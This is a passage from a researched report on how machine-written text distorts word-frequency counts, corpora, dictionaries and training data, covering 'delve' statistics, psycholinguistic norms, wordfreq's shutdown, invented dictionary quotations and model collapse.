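The podcast results give a rough idea of how much of the rise in writing could come from people adopting model wording. In Thelwall and Kousha's data, the share of scientific articles containing "delve" rose from 0.5% in 2022 to 4.9% in 2024. If scientists had increased their own use of the word by 44%, as science and technology podcasters did, the share would have reached only about 0.7%. Adoption would then explain about 5% of the rise, and text that models wrote or edited would explain most of it. Scientists may have adopted the word more readily than podcasters, but their own use would have had to grow about tenfold to explain the whole increase. Anderson's team also conclude from the contrast between speech and writing that people using models as tools probably caused most of the rise in writing.

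It is less clear whether changes in news come from writers adopting model wording or from machine-generated text in the corpus. The 20 marker words that Juzek tracked in English news rose by 25.5%, close to the 23% average in Anderson's podcasts, so uptake could in principle explain most of that change. However, the two studies used different word lists, and their results for single words can differ: "emphasize" rose 43% in English news but fell slightly in the podcasts. Neither uptake nor contamination can therefore be assumed for every word in a news corpus.

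The distinction matters when a researcher corrects a count. Suppose people used a word 10 times per million before ChatGPT and now use it 14.4 times, while models use it 100 times per million and wrote 24% of the corpus. The observed frequency is then 34.9 per million. Dividing by an inflation factor based on the old human frequency gives 11.0, which removes most of the real growth. Subtracting the models' contribution gives the correct 14.4 if the estimates of the machine share and the models' frequency are right.

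Deleting all marker words, or every text that contains them, would be worse, because a dictionary editor using the corpus would have no evidence that people had begun to use "boast" and "meticulous" more often, or that some had begun to avoid "delve". Corpus builders should keep the words and record what they know about who or what produced each text.

A collection of recent, unscripted speech with recording dates would help researchers check changes they find in writing, but it would have to be large. Anderson's dataset was too small to establish a 47% rise in "delve", and it is roughly twice the size of the spoken part of the British National Corpus, which has about 10 million words.

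## Tests of frequency norms against human behaviour

Researchers can check counts from written text against recorded speech. Psychologists can also test whether a word's published frequency predicts how quickly people recognise it. The usual test is lexical decision, in which a participant sees a string of letters, such as "muffin" or "miffun", and presses a key to indicate whether it is a real word. A computer records the answer and the response time.

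### How psychologists compare norms

Researchers have collected lexical decision data for tens of thousands of words. To compare two frequency norms, they test which one explains more of the variance in the same response times. Brysbaert, Mandera and Keuleers (2018) report in *The word frequency effect in word processing* that frequency typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance. Much of that overlaps with other properties, such as a word's length and the age at which people learn it. After allowing for these, frequency explains about 5% to 10%.

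Brysbaert and New (2009), in *Moving beyond Kucera and Francis*, used response times to test the word-frequency norms that psychologists had relied on for decades. The influential 1967 Kucera and Francis list did badly. Frequencies from film and television subtitles predicted response times better than frequencies from written sources, at least for words of one or two syllables. The number of different contexts a word appears in was a better predictor than its total number of occurrences.

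The 2018 review concludes that the best norms come from language the participants have probably encountered. For students, that means subtitles, social media and blogs, while books sometimes work better for older people. For predicting response times, it doesn't matter who wrote the words. If students now read a lot of model text, "intricate" may have become more familiar to them, and a corpus with the right amount of such text could predict their response times better than one without it. But a web corpus also counts machine-written pages that hardly anyone reads.

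### How much text a norm needs

Brysbaert and New also found that a larger corpus improves prediction up to a size of 16 to 30 million words, beyond which extra text made no practical difference. Many corpora that predate ChatGPT, including the British National Corpus and the British subtitle corpus SUBTLEX-UK, are well above that size. They should therefore remain adequate for common words, whose frequencies mostly change slowly.

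A word that people use once per 10 million words would appear only about twice in a corpus of 20 million. Counting such rare words reliably requires a much larger corpus, which usually means using web text, and recent crawls include model output.

New words are a harder problem, because a researcher who wants the frequency of "covid" has to use newer text.

Lexical decision is also a poor test for contamination, because a norm can predict response times well and still give the wrong frequency for individual words such as "delve". Suppose that machine-written text raised the Zipf values of 400 words in a list of 40,000 by 0.5 each, making their counts about three times too high. If the list's values had a standard deviation of 1 and the errors were unrelated to frequency, the contaminated list would still correlate with the correct one at about 0.999, and the two would predict response times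 almost equally well.

### Frequencies from generated children's stories

A frequency norm can predict human behaviour well even when a model wrote the whole corpus. Schepens, Woloszyn and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Generate Useful Linguistic Corpora?*, tested this with German children, for whom suitable texts are scarce. They compared a generated corpus with childLex, a corpus of 500 children's books with 9.9 million words. For each book, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the title, and the readers' age if known, and asked 20 times for a text for children. The resulting 10,000 texts averaged 625 words and cost about $16 in total.

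The generated corpus contained 46,409 different word forms, compared with 182,454 in childLex, and the gap remained large after the team adjusted for corpus size. The two sets of word frequencies correlated at 0.88, or 0.69 on a logarithmic scale, which gives rare words more influence.

Some words differed greatly in frequency. *Namens* ("by the name of") occurred 1,414 times per million words in the generated texts and 31 times in childLex, possibly because the model was imitating the English story opening "There was an X called Y". Several common words from the books, including *offenbar* ("evidently"), *rasch* ("quickly") and *guckte* ("looked"), never appeared in the generated texts.

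The team then used both corpora to predict response times from *The Developmental Lexicon Project* (Schröter and Schroeder, 2017), which tested 800 children and two groups of adults on 1,152 German words. The analysis controlled for each word's length, the age at which people learn it and its similarity to other words. For Grades 1 to 4, the generated corpus predicted response times better than childLex, DWDS (a corpus of adult books and newspapers) or a subtitle corpus. The subtitle corpus did best for Grade 6, and DWDS for adults.

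The improvement was small. For Grade 2, the model with generated frequencies explained 67.8% of the variance, compared with 67.2% for the model with childLex frequencies. The test also included few of the words on which the corpora differ most. Words that occur fewer than 10 times per million made up only a quarter of the test words, but 95% of the words in childLex.

The choice of corpus mattered more for the estimated size of the frequency effect, which for Grade 2 was about a third smaller with the generated frequencies. Schepens and colleagues attribute the smaller effect partly to words missing from the generated texts, which therefore have a frequency of zero. Those zeros may also explain the better prediction, since a word the model never used in a children's story may be one that many children don't know. Children's writers sometimes choose unusual words for literary effect, so childLex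 includes words that young readers have barely learned.

### Results from other models and settings

Schepens's team generated eight more corpora to test how much the result depended on the model and its settings. Four came from a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with prompts for children or adults and lower or higher temperature. All four predicted children's response times better than childLex did. The texts written for adults predicted adults' response times better than those written for children, but DWDS still predicted them best.

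One of these corpora used the same temperature and target audience as the first corpus, but its predictions were much worse. The team suspects that the change of model version was responsible. The new corpus was also nearly four times as large, with texts less than half as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 generated the last four corpora, with each model producing one of short texts and one of long texts. The short Llama texts gave better predictions for children than any other corpus in the study. One of the DeepSeek corpora did worse than childLex, although the long DeepSeek texts had a larger vocabulary than the children's books. Many of the rare words in those long texts were odd combinations such as *Vollmond-tanz* ("full-moon-dance"), and the texts contained only about a third of childLex's words.

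Among the ten corpora, those with more words that occurred only once tended to predict children's response times less well, with a correlation of −0.69. This is weak evidence that a small vocabulary itself improves prediction, because there were only ten corpora and most came from the same handful of models. In the second experiment, raising the temperature increased both vocabulary variety and prediction accuracy.

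*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that model texts used longer, rarer and more varied words than comparable human texts, so not all model text has a small vocabulary. It also predicted that readers would need more time per word. Word frequencies from such text might suit young children much less well.

### Familiarity ratings from a model

Researchers can also ask a model directly how familiar a word is. In *Moving beyond word frequency based on tally counting*, Brysbaert, Martinez and Reviriego Vasallo (2024) did this with GPT-4 for more than 400,000 English words and phrases. They report that the ratings predicted performance in lexical decision and reading aloud better than the best available frequency norms.

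Martínez, Conde and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated estimates of familiarity, concreteness, valence and arousal*, summarise the English results more cautiously. The AI-generated ratings correlated at 0.80 with human ratings of 4,515 words. They predicted whether people would recognise a word better than frequency did, but were only about as good as frequency at predicting how quickly people would recognise it, once word length was taken into account.

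For their own Spanish study, Martínez's team asked GPT-4o to rate each word from 1 to 7 and averaged the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. *Cantina* ("canteen") scored between 3 and 4, because the model gave a probability of 52% to 4 and 44% to 3. In one test of 7,492 words, these scores correlated at 0.57 with accuracy, compared with 0.39 for the best frequency norm. For response times, the correlations were 0.69 for the model's scores and 0.62 for the frequency norm, ignoring the minus sign. Frequency was slightly better at predicting how quickly people read words aloud.

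Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, repeated the work in German with GPT-4o mini. They also fine-tuned the model on 6,000 human ratings. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with people's performance, again ignoring minus signs.

| Test words | Performance measure | Word frequency | Model familiarity | Fine-tuned familiarity |
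|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 words | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 460 words | Response time | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 451 words | Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 451 words | Response time | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 2,154 words | Accuracy | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 2,154 words | Response time | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1,810 compound nouns | Time spent looking at the word | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The model's ratings usually did better than frequency, though most differences were modest. The gains came mainly from words with Zipf values below 4. German compounds are written as single words, so a corpus may contain few or no examples of a word that every reader understands, such as *Fußballfanatiker* ("football fanatic"). Counts can also be too high. The rare German verb *darren*, meaning to dry something in an oven, has a fairly high frequency because subtitles often contain the English name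 Darren.

The model made large errors, especially with taboo words. People gave *Hakenkreuz* ("swastika") an average familiarity rating of 6.35 out of 7, while the model gave it 1.02. The model also rated the non-taboo word *Ecktisch* ("corner table") at 1.06, compared with 5.75 from people.

### Could the models have memorised the norms?

Published ratings and frequency lists are available online, so a model's training data may include them. If so, the model's ratings could partly be copies of the data that researchers use to test them. Martínez's team acknowledge this and recommend collecting new human ratings for comparison.

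Conde's team collected new familiarity ratings for about 11,000 German words. The original model's ratings correlated with the new ones at 0.85, and the fine-tuned model's at 0.91 on 5,000 words it had not been trained on. The correlations are good evidence that the model can estimate familiarity, because it can't have memorised ratings that didn't exist when it was trained. However, it could have learned from older ratings of some of the same words, or from published frequency lists and response times.

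*Assessing the Validity of LLM-Derived Psycholinguistic Measures* (Schepens, 2026) proposes a more direct test. It uses two models whose training data is public, so researchers can check whether the data included existing familiarity ratings. The preregistered plan is to compare the models' ratings with frequencies from childLex and DWDS as predictors of German children's response times. The abstract reports no results. Good predictions from a model that was not trained on the ratings would largely answer the objection that models may be repeating ratings from their training data.

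Most published ratings come from commercial models, which nobody outside the company can check in this way. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, recommend using a fully open model if its ratings agree well enough with people's. In their experience, though, commercial models still performed significantly better.

### Prediction is not a record of use

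A measure can predict word recognition well without recording how often people use a word. *Fußballfanatiker* is familiar but rare, so a high familiarity rating would be correct but the wrong figure for a dictionary editor who needs its frequency. In one older German study, students rated how often words occur in speech and writing. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with frequency counts and at only 0.55 with GPT-4o mini's familiarity ratings.

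An editor who relied on the generated stories would also wrongly infer that *rasch* and *guckte* don't occur in German children's books. Yet the stories predicted children's response times better than the books did. Schepens's team conclude that generated text can't replace human text.

A measure that predicts familiarity is enough for a psychologist who needs two lists of equally familiar words, even if it doesn't record how often people have written them. But a study of how encounters with words affect reading requires a record of those encounters. A model's rating can't provide one because it combines many influences that the researcher can't separate.

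### Other groups and languages

The evidence comes mainly from adults and from a few well-resourced languages. In German, fine-tuning on adults' ratings improved predictions for adults but not for children. In Spanish, GPT-4o rated how exciting words are, and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with those of adults in a large study but at −0.04 with those of seven-year-olds. Excitement is a different property from familiarity, but the result shows how badly a model's default answers can fit a particular group.

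Fine-tuning needs human data from the group in question, which researchers often lack. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave useful estimates of reading times and of how memorable sentences are, while results without fine-tuning were very mixed.

People can also supply new norms without a corpus. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) counts how often participants give each word when asked what another word brings to mind. It compares these counts with subtitle frequencies as predictors of response times for the same 1,152 German words. Such norms can include new words and record what people themselves produce, although collecting them takes far more work than prompting a model.

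### Labelled and unlabelled model text

The success of these norms does not justify leaving machine-written text in a reference corpus. Schepens's team knew which model wrote each text, with which settings and for which readers. They could compare the texts with human books, find the missing words and see that a second attempt worked less well. A web corpus has no such records, and most of its model text was not written for the people whose reading a psychologist wants to predict.

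Labels also keep model ratings separate from corpus frequencies. Conde's German word list has separate columns for the model's familiarity ratings and for frequencies from subtitles, blogs, tweets and newspapers, so a researcher can compare them or ignore the ratings. Researchers can't separate human from machine text in a single count from a mixed corpus. Martínez's team also warn that future models may learn from text that earlier models wrote. Those models' familiarity ratings could then increasingly describe the language of models instead of people.

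## Reports from dictionary makers and corpus builders

Corpus builders have responded differently to text whose origin they can't establish. The maintainer of one widely used word list stopped adding text, while the company behind some of the largest web corpora still collects text but removes sites with machine-generated content. Several dictionary publishers emphasise that people write their definitions, but say little about machine-written text in the evidence for those definitions.

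### Why wordfreq stopped

Wordfreq is a free software library that gives the frequency of words in more than 40 languages. Robyn Speer built it from eight kinds of source, including Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. Speer explains in the project's guide, *wordfreq*, that the data is a snapshot of usage up to about 2021. Some of it is much older, with book counts from 2012 and one news collection from 2014.

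For each word, the library drops the highest and lowest frequencies among its sources and averages the rest. This gives some protection against machine-written text. Suppose people use a word 10 times per million in all seven English sources, and model text raises the figure to 31.6 in one of them. The library drops that source and still gives 10. If model text raised the figure to 31.6 in four sources, the library would drop only one of them and give about 23. An updated version could easily have had this problem, because web pages, Wikipedia, news, Twitter and Reddit can all contain model text.

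In 2024, Speer announced that she would not update the wordfreq data again. *Why wordfreq will not be updated* gives three reasons. The first is that language models have filled the web with text "written by no one to communicate nothing", which distorts the counts. She writes, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." She says, for example, that ChatGPT raised the overall frequency of "delve" about tenfold.

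Her second reason is that previously free data became expensive or unavailable. Twitter ended free access for software in February 2023, and Reddit began restricting its own that April, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'*. Any update would therefore have lacked fresh text from two of the eight kinds of source, even if the web contained no machine-generated text.

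Speer's third reason is that she objects on principle to how far generative AI, and data controlled by OpenAI and Google, now dominate research on language software. She adds that people have good reason to distrust anyone who collects their writing in bulk. She doesn't want to work on anything that could benefit generative AI or be mistaken for it.

The end of wordfreq is weaker evidence of contamination than headlines suggested, because it records an experienced maintainer's judgement, and two of her three reasons would apply even if the web contained no machine-generated text. Her claim about post-2021 usage is also too strong as a general statement, because recordings of unscripted speech do provide information about it. A tenfold rise in "delve" matches the counts from scientific papers, but podcasters' use of the word rose far less. Her conclusion is much easier to defend for text from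 the open web, which was one of wordfreq's main sources.

### Was the web already polluted?

When the notice reached the technology forum Hacker News, a commenter called voytec said the web had been a poor source for years because site owners wrote for Google's ranking system instead of for readers, using one-sentence paragraphs and repeated keywords. Another commenter answered that people had still written most of that text, so it was good enough for basic word counts as long as a corpus also included books, news and blogs. A third thought keyword-stuffed pages were more objectionable than machine-generated text, because their word frequencies should be unnatural, whereas a model trained on ordinary text should reproduce ordinary frequencies.

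Measurements support part of voytec's argument, since spam had inflated the count for "Viagra" in Suchomel's web corpus almost 70-fold. The third commenter's expectation is roughly right for base models, but not for the instruction-tuned models that people use.

The larger difference is that fluent model text is harder for corpus builders to identify and remove than spam. Speer acknowledged that her sources had always contained spam, but said it was manageable and often identifiable. A commenter on Language Hat's *Wordfreq Shuts Down* also said that traditional corpora were noisy, but that future ones will need more careful and more expensive selection than scraping the web.

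### Invented quotations for "apeurance"

Generated text can also enter the record through dictionaries. In *The challenge of AI-generated neology*, Poix and Shevchenko describe an example from Poix's research on the French suffix *-ance*. The suffix forms nouns such as *gouvernance* ("governance"), and speakers have recently begun to use it more freely.

The research started with 450 nouns from five sources, including a French web corpus from 2023. The researchers looked more closely at nouns missing from some of the sources, because these might be new. One was *apeurance*, from *apeurer* ("to frighten"), whose standard noun is *apeurement*. The word was interesting because French verbs like *apeurer* had traditionally not formed nouns in *-ance*, apart from *attirance* ("attraction"). Other linguists had found that the newer nouns could refer both to what causes a feeling and to the person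 who feels it. A clear example of *apeurance* would have been further evidence of that change.

The word *apeurance* appeared in a travel book from 1930 and a poem from 2016, but neither gave enough context to settle its meaning. Wiktionnaire, the French edition of the volunteer-written dictionary Wiktionary, had a more useful example, about a pit bull whose *apeurance* had driven off several intruders. An anonymous contributor had added the sentence in 2013 without citing a source.

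In July 2024, the dictionary on the website La langue française included three AI-generated quotations, polished sentences about darkness, masks and old tales. The model had also invented the writers named beneath them, Henri de la Fontel, Claire Valmont and Étienne Lebrun. A note beside each quotation identified it as fictional and AI-generated.

Nicolas Le Roux, the site's founder, explained in November 2024 how this had happened. For less than a year, the site had used OpenAI's models to expand abbreviations in definitions taken from other dictionaries, and to invent quotations where it had none. It had chosen its headwords by taking Wiktionnaire's index and removing proper nouns. An entry that one anonymous person wrote in 2013 had thus become an entry in a second dictionary, supported by invented evidence. The site has since removed all the invented quotations. Le Roux said they had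 added little value because the AI couldn't always find the right context for a word.

By then, three of the six quotations that Poix and Shevchenko present for *apeurance* were machine-generated. Dictionary editors usually ask for several examples from different writers so that they don't rely on thin evidence. The *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED) requires several independent examples and use over a reasonable time, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Evolution of technology plays into latest Oxford English Dictionary update*. The three generated quotations, attributed to invented authors, could appear to be independent examples even though one company's software produced them all.

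The labels kept the researchers from being misled, but a label on a web page can easily get lost. A program that splits the page into sentences might store a quotation without the note that follows it, and another site might copy only the quotation. Lexicographers are most likely to meet such material when they research rare words. Lexicoblog's *Language data and permissions* (2023), a post by a working lexicographer, describes turning to other online sources when a publisher's corpus has few examples of a new or specialised use. Editors insist on caution then, and the lexicographer prefers to use the other sources only to interpret the few corpus examples.

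Poix and Shevchenko also asked a chatbot for a dictionary entry on "afearance", their English equivalent of the French word. The entry labelled the word archaic and traced it to late Middle English. When they accepted the chatbot's offer of more detail, it produced a sentence supposedly from "Middle English texts". They found the result so convincing that a reader could easily miss the errors. Publishing it would add to the apparent evidence for a word with almost no history.

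This is one word on one website, so it can't show how common such entries are. Poix and Shevchenko know of no model-coined word that has entered general use. The case does show that dictionary makers can't safely count other dictionaries as independent evidence, which was already true when only Wiktionnaire was involved.

### What Sketch Engine removes

Sketch Engine still adds recent web text to its corpora. *From Word of the Year to Word of the Week*, by Herman, Jakubíček and colleagues, describes its Trend corpora, which track 25 languages through news feeds, the lists of latest articles that websites publish. A program checks the feeds every four hours and collects up to 180,000 new articles on a weekday. Staff find most of the feeds by hand and look at each website before adding it.

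Herman's team exclude feeds, or documents from particular websites, if the content is machine-generated or malformed, for example because of broken characters. They don't say how much generated text a site may carry before they exclude it. The automatic cleaning that follows is unlikely to catch what the staff miss, because it removes only page clutter, text in other languages and duplicates.

Removing whole sites works best when they publish little besides machine-generated text. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, has identified 3,006 such "AI content farms" and finds another 300 to 500 each month. It uses Pangram's detector to find candidates, and its analysts then remove false positives. A corpus builder could use a list like this without judging each article, but would have to update it constantly.

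Site lists are much less useful for ordinary newspapers, where machine-written articles appear beside human ones. The English Trend corpus added 4.6 billion tokens in the year to June 2025. Russell and colleagues found that a model had written or helped to write 9.1% of articles in American newspapers that summer. If the same percentage of the new tokens came from such articles, they would total about 420 million, roughly four times the size of the British National Corpus. The true figure could be quite different, because the corpus draws on feeds from many countries and Russell's team counted articles, not words.

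The Trend corpora have reliable dates, which many web corpora lack. The feed usually supplies the time of publication, so a researcher can separate articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. The English corpus has plenty of earlier text, since about 86% of its 99.7 billion tokens come from a predecessor project that collected news from 2014 to 2022.

Most of the other languages have no such baseline. For 18 of the 25, including German, Spanish, Polish and Russian, collection began after ChatGPT's release and the corpus doesn't yet include the predecessor's data. A researcher who sees a marker word becoming more common in one of those corpora has to use a different corpus, with a different mix of sources, to check how common it was before 2022. Herman's team are adding the older data for the languages that have it, which would help considerably.

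Sketch Engine also builds web corpora from general crawls, and its practice there began with efforts to combat spam. Its *csTenTen* describes a Czech corpus of 5.8 billion tokens, which the company downloaded in September and October 2023. Staff did the usual check for spam and poor text semi-manually, on samples from sites that hold 82% of the corpus's texts. The description doesn't mention language models.

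The timing probably limited the damage, because estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply that about 5% of web pages in all languages contained machine-written text in autumn 2023, far below the current share. Such checks would work much less well on a crawl made now. They rely on a reader noticing that a text is bad, and the company's older automatic rules also look for bad text. In 2013, for example, it deleted Czech paragraphs in which more than 20% of the words were not recognised by a program. Model text rarely contains that many unknown words, so the rule would mostly remove human slang and typing errors.

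### What publishers have stated

Dictionary publishers' public statements are mostly about the writing of entries. Merriam-Webster says on its chatbot's page that human editors write and maintain all its definitions, thesaurus entries and articles. It doesn't say there whether the editors accept machine-written text as evidence of usage.

Wendalyn Nichols, the Cambridge Dictionary's publishing manager, told The Next Web (2023) that human experts who track changes in the language make the dictionary trustworthy. The Bookseller's *Cambridge Dictionary adds new definition for slop to reflect low quality content* reports that her colleague Colin McIntosh warned of growing amounts of low-quality AI content when the dictionary added a new sense of "slop". Neither comment includes a policy for the texts in Cambridge's corpus.

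The Oxford Monitor Corpus of English takes automatic feeds from online media, according to Stuff's *Slop, vibe coding and glazing* (2025), so contaminated news is a greater risk for Oxford. Oxford Languages' *Human-curated vs AI-generated language data* (2026) promises customers that trained linguists review every entry and that the evidence comes from "curated corpora". The article is a sales pitch for Oxford's data and doesn't explain how the company keeps machine-written text out of those corpora.

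Oxford defines human-curated data as content that trained people have created or reviewed, and adds that the difference "is not who wrote it" but whether someone checked and documented it. That standard is sensible for dictionary definitions, because a good definition is correct whoever drafted it, but it leaves a gap for quotations, which are evidence only if somebody used the word. A lexicographer could review a model's sentence, find nothing wrong with it and still have no evidence that anyone talks that way.

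The OED has begun using a language model for a task that avoids this problem. Oxford University Press (2026) describes a trial version of the OED AI Quotations Finder, which uses a model to match passages from EarlyPrint, a corpus of early printed English, to the dictionary's senses. The model may match a passage to the wrong sense, but it doesn't write the passages, so a reader can check the original book.

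Mark Davies, who created the News on the Web corpus and runs English-Corpora.org, similarly argues in *Why not just use AI instead of corpora?* (2026) that models can explain corpus data well but are poor at generating it. For example, when asked which nouns most often follow "dark", they gave answers that didn't match the corpus well. He was more positive in 2025, when he found that models' lists of collocates were generally better than those from corpora, according to Sydney Corpus Lab's *Generative AI in corpus linguistics*.

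Davies's 2026 article discusses what users should ask a model to do, but not machine-written news in his corpora. Of these, News on the Web is the most exposed to such text. Herman's team report that it takes articles from about 1,200 websites and that software cleans and indexes each day's texts in four to five hours, which leaves little time for anyone to read them. Davies's Corpus of Contemporary American English ends in 2019, so it doesn't have this problem.

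Machine-generated text can influence a dictionary even when its makers promise that people write the definitions. *Lexicom at 25* (Rundell, Jakubíček and colleagues, 2025), a history of a training course for lexicographers, explains that nobody can read tens of thousands of examples of a common word, so editors usually start from an automatic summary of its collocates. In some projects, software drafts the whole dictionary from a corpus and people then correct the draft. An editor who works in either way may never see the sentences that made a collocate look common, and so is less likely to notice if many of them sound machine-generated.

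### Small languages

In a small language, a single publisher can determine what the corpus records. This table gives figures for five of the Trend corpora as of July 2025.

| Language | Tokens | Websites | Share from the largest website |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7 billion | 319,269 | 2.8% |
| Estonian | 287 million | 567 | 33.0% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 12.4 million | 77 | 36.6% |
| Maltese | 11.3 million | 10 | 48.9% |
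| Irish | 3.1 million | 10 | 88.1% |

The Irish figure is for the news site Tuairisc.ie. If a site with that share of a corpus began using a model to write a quarter of its words, the machine share of the whole corpus would rise to 22%, even if people still wrote everything on the other sites. A word with an overuse ratio of 10 would then appear three times as often as it should. If the largest English site did the same, the machine share of the English corpus would rise by less than one percentage point.

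The concentration also makes machine-generated text easier to track. A builder can't ask 319,269 websites how they write their articles, but an agreement with a single newsroom to record which articles involved a model would cover most of the Irish corpus. This wouldn't require a detector, which matters because detectors perform badly in many smaller languages, as the tests on Kazakh showed. It also wouldn't solve the older problem that one newsroom's house style can pass for the usage of a whole language.

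Combining several sources, as wordfreq does, helps less in these languages. Fourteen of wordfreq's languages have only three sources each, so only one figure remains after the library drops the highest and lowest figures. For Lithuanian, the three sources are Wikipedia, subtitles and web pages. If model text raised a word's frequency from 10 to 31.6 per million in both Wikipedia and the web pages, the library would give 31.6, even though the subtitles would still have the correct figure of 10. Speer found too little data to include Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian.

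Machine translation has been a problem for corpus builders for longer than chatbots have. In 2014, Sketch Engine removed two websites' machine-translated pages from its Czech corpus, and the 2019 Estonian crawl also contained machine-translated text. The translation test by Russell and colleagues showed that current detectors can miss such text.

A poor translation can distort a word's meaning as well as its frequency. Poix and Shevchenko gave their *apeurance* examples to the translation program DeepL, which translated the word as "fear" in one sentence, left it in French in another and rendered it as "great stamina" in a sentence about a pit bull. An English corpus built from such output would contain fluent sentences with the wrong word in them. Such errors are more likely in languages with little text for a model to learn from, where language models tend to work less well, according to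 the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*.

Wikipedia can bring these errors into a corpus. It is often one of the largest free texts in a small language, and wordfreq uses it for every language it covers. Larger corpora also include it, and the Ukrainian Wikipedia supplies 5.5% of the Ukrainian Trend corpus. The Greenlandic edition is an extreme case. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who had taken over running it, deleted almost all of its articles. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of them, and many had used machine translation. A corpus built from the edition before the deletions would have contained very little text by Greenlandic speakers. Wikipedia's language committee later agreed to close the edition.

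The number of articles in a small Wikipedia is therefore a poor guide to its value as evidence. A corpus builder would do better to ask a fluent speaker to read a random sample before including any of its articles. The Irish corpus has only 4,855 documents, so a few people could read a large part of it.

### Does machine text belong in a reference corpus?

Some people think corpus builders should count machine-generated text. A Hacker News commenter, PhunkyPhil, argued that if models' word choices are unusual, people will soon adopt them anyway, so wordfreq might as well include the text and accept that models affect how people speak. This is a serious argument for norms meant to predict word recognition, because recognition depends on what people have read, whoever or whatever wrote it.

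The evidence on speech doesn't support the prediction that people will follow machine usage, at least for "delve", which podcasters took up modestly and then used less than expected. A web corpus is also a poor record of what people read. Machine-written text is less common on well-known sites and in large newspapers, so counting every page equally would exaggerate how much of it people encounter on the web. The corpus would also lack the answers people read in chatbots, which no crawler collects. A norm based on what people read would require weighting texts by audience and finding a way to sample chatbot answers.

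Poix and Shevchenko raise a more basic objection for dictionaries. They cite the linguist Elena Tognini-Bonelli, who wrote that corpus linguists generally expect a corpus to contain natural, authentic language, and they doubt that text from a program that predicts the next word fits that description. Someone replying to voytec proposes a more practical test: whether a person wrote the text in the hope that another person might read it. Keyword-stuffed recipes pass that test, unlike generated ones. Edited text falls in between, since a person may have chosen to keep every word the model suggested.

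A corpus that stops at 2021 or 2022 avoids these questions. Commenters compared older text to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which manufacturers of sensitive instruments value because it contains no fallout. One commenter, jgrahamc, has kept a list of uncontaminated datasets since 2023, using ChatGPT's release as the cut-off. Another listed earlier possible cut-offs, such as the releases of GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in June 2020. The choice of date matters little for word counts, because few people used models to write for the web before ChatGPT.

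A closed corpus remains adequate for common words, and its figures can't get worse. But it will never contain newer words, including much of the vocabulary of AI. One example is "vibe coding", which Collins chose as its word of the year for 2025 (RTÉ, 2025). A publisher that had stopped collecting text in 2022 would have to find evidence for such words elsewhere, probably on the open web.

A corpus could keep growing if it accepted only texts of known origin. The OED comes close to this for its quotations, because its editors list their electronic sources and anyone can trace them, though a model may still have written a traceable article. Recordings of speech, and writing that researchers watched being produced, are better evidence of authorship but cost far more per word. Voluntary declarations are cheaper but weaker evidence. One commenter in the wordfreq thread expected any scheme in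 which people sign their work to fail on a large scale, because somebody would automate the signing. That is a good reason to rely on agreements with known publishers instead of anonymous websites' labels for their own text.

Monitor corpora need more text than such agreements can provide, so their builders must either filter out machine-generated text or label it. Filtering keeps the corpus easy to use. A student who looks up "intricate" gets one figure, with much of the contamination gone, and doesn't have to understand detectors. Filtering is clearly right for obvious content farms, since a lexicographer loses nothing when a site with no human writers is removed. When builders filter newspapers or personal blogs, however, the detector's mistakes become permanent, and they most often remove the work of people whose writing resembles a model's.

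Labelling uses the same imperfect detectors but keeps the flagged text in the corpus. Researchers can compare a word's frequency in flagged and unflagged articles, set a stricter threshold, or later run a better detector and replace the labels. Sketch Engine already stores each article's source and date and, for many languages, its topic and genre, so a detector score would be one more field. However, most users may ignore that field and quote frequencies that include flagged text. Corpus builders can reduce this risk by excluding flagged text from the default search and letting researchers add it back.

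The best choice for most growing corpora is to remove sites that publish almost nothing but generated text, label the rest, and keep the original files. Builders should record the detector's name, version and threshold with each label, since a change of detector could otherwise look like a change in the language. In small languages, where detectors are weakest and publishers are few, a note from the newsroom would be a better label than a detector's score.

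## Training data: experiments and monitoring

Companies that train language models have the same measurement problem as dictionary makers because they rely on much of the same text. Datasets refined from Common Crawl made up over 80% of the training text of GPT-3 and of Meta's Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). A base model learns from such text how common each word is. If models wrote 24% of the training text, a base model trained on it would learn a frequency of 31.6 per million words for the earlier example word, which people use 10 times per million.

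Post-training could then raise the frequency again. If it multiplied the base model's frequency by ten, the new model would use the word 316 times per million. A corpus with 24% of its text from that model would contain the word about 83 times per million. This loop is an inference, and it assumes that post-training always has the same relative effect. The decline of "delve" in newer models suggests that the effect can shrink or reverse.

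### How rare words disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known warning about such loops. It defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and gradually becomes less faithful to the original data. Rare events disappear in early collapse, and by late collapse the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original.

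Chance alone can start the loss of rare words. Suppose a model's word probabilities exactly match the word frequencies in its training text. The model generates a new corpus of the same size, and the next model is trained on that corpus. A word that occurred once in the human corpus will occur once on average in the generated one, but there is a 37% chance that it won't occur at all. If it doesn't, the next model has no example of the word to learn from, and the word is permanently lost.

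The table shows the results of this calculation for words of different frequencies. In the last column, 10% of every training set is human text, in which the word keeps its original frequency.

| Occurrences in the human corpus | Chance of being missing from the first generated corpus | From the tenth | From the tenth, with 10% human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 66% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | 29% |
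| 10 | Under 0.01% | 18% | 2% |
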